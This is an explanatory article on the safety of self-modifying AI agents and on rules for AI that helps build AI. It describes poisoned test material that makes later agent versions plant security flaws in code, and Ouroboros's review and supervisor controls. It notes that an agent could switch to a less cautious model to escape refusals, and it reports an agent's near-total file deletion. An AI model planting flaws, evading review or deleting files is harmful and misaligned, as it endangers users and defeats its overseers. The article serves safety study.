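The idea goes back to a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. He described a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, with a hidden change that inserted a secret entrance into another program. The compiler also inserted the hidden change into any new compiler it translated. Someone could therefore find nothing wrong in the compiler's source code, translate it again and still get a compromised compiler. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

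In a self-modifying agent, each version helps to write the next one, much as Thompson's compiler did. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether harmful test material could have a similar effect on three such agents from earlier research. They found that it could make later versions of some agents put security flaws into programs they wrote for ordinary tasks, although nobody had tampered with the agents' own code.

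The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. It worked only for some models and some kinds of flaw, and it worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers altered that system. The original version includes an instruction to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, which seems to have protected it. The instruction was meant to keep agents from becoming too specialised, so a rule that makes test scores more meaningful can also make an agent safer.

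When the attack worked, it was hard to undo. Roesner and Kohno found that the flaws often remained after further rounds of improvement with clean material, including general security tests. Restoring a version from before the contamination is therefore safer than trying to train the flaws away, but it requires a record of which test material each version used. Owners can also check where their tests come from and try each new version on tasks from an unrelated source.

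### Agents that break themselves

A self-modifying agent can also damage the code that lets it make changes. This happened to about half of the new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could go back to working versions in its archive. Such failures waste only time and money in a research project, but an agent that people rely on every day needs to catch bad changes before they take effect.

Ouroboros, the agent that works while it evolves, has the most elaborate protections of the systems described here. Razzhigaev and colleagues divide it into code that the agent can change and a supervisor program that starts and stops it. A proposed change goes through several steps:

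1. Automatic checks look for basic faults.
2. The system calculates a fingerprint of the change, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the text.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution. The change can't pass if too few of the reviewers respond.
4. The system calculates the fingerprint again and cancels the change if it no longer matches.

The second fingerprint prevents the agent from getting approval for one change and installing another. One of the system's settings adds another reviewer to look at how the change fits with the rest of the code. The system also saves each accepted version, so the owner can restore an earlier one.

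Some boundaries don't depend on the reviewers. The agent can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools, and messages from the public can't directly trigger a change to its code. The supervisor handles the operator's emergency stop command before the agent can process it. The agent also can't use ordinary editing tools to change the files containing the review rules, unless the owner chooses a mode that allows such edits after a review.

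Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent that can choose which company's model it runs on could switch to a less cautious one by changing a single setting. The scaffold would look the same to users, but the agent might accept requests it used to refuse. Ouroboros therefore treats a model change as something to record and audit.

By August 2026, Hope, the longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, had submitted 1,522 changes to itself for review. The review panel had recently been blocking 63.5 per cent of submissions. The reviewers were therefore not approving everything, but the block rate doesn't measure how many blocked changes were dangerous or how many bad ones got through.

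Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted being shut down. In one episode, a deletion removed nearly all the files in a working copy before the system had saved them as a version. A rescue routine started automatically, and an operator then reset the system. The routine was in the part of the system that the agent can change, which the researchers give as a reason for keeping the power to stop and restore the agent outside that part.

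They also acknowledge that the models on the panel can share the agent's blind spots. If each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of them. If they all make the same mistakes, 20 per cent will get through, as with a single reviewer. Models trained on similar data are likely to fall somewhere in between. Using models from different companies may help, and so may having a person read the most important changes.

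### Limits on AI that builds AI

The safeguards described so far apply to agents that change themselves. The largest AI companies have also written rules for models that speed up AI research, but these rules mostly concern successor models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and the company must then protect it with stronger security. A model reaches the higher one if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI also counts this threshold as reached if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. It commits to stopping further development at the higher threshold until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

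The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its first threshold at a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Before going further, the company must explain in writing how it has reduced the risk that such a model will pursue its own goals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of when it would need stronger security. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also about a doubling, though from a later starting period, so leading companies may not be far from such thresholds.

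These documents share a weakness because the companies that write them also decide when a model has reached a threshold and can change the rules. Governments have so far mostly asked for information. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which includes using them to build successors.

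In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei does not support a general pause in AI development.

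The length of the wait is reasonable for a first investigation, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. But some problems may take longer to appear. A law would also need to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by building a series of slightly stronger models. The wait wouldn't necessarily apply to an agent that rewrites its own scaffold or notes without helping to build a new model.

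Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion has some basis, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. It explains the waiting period less well, because waiting would most hurt the companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic.
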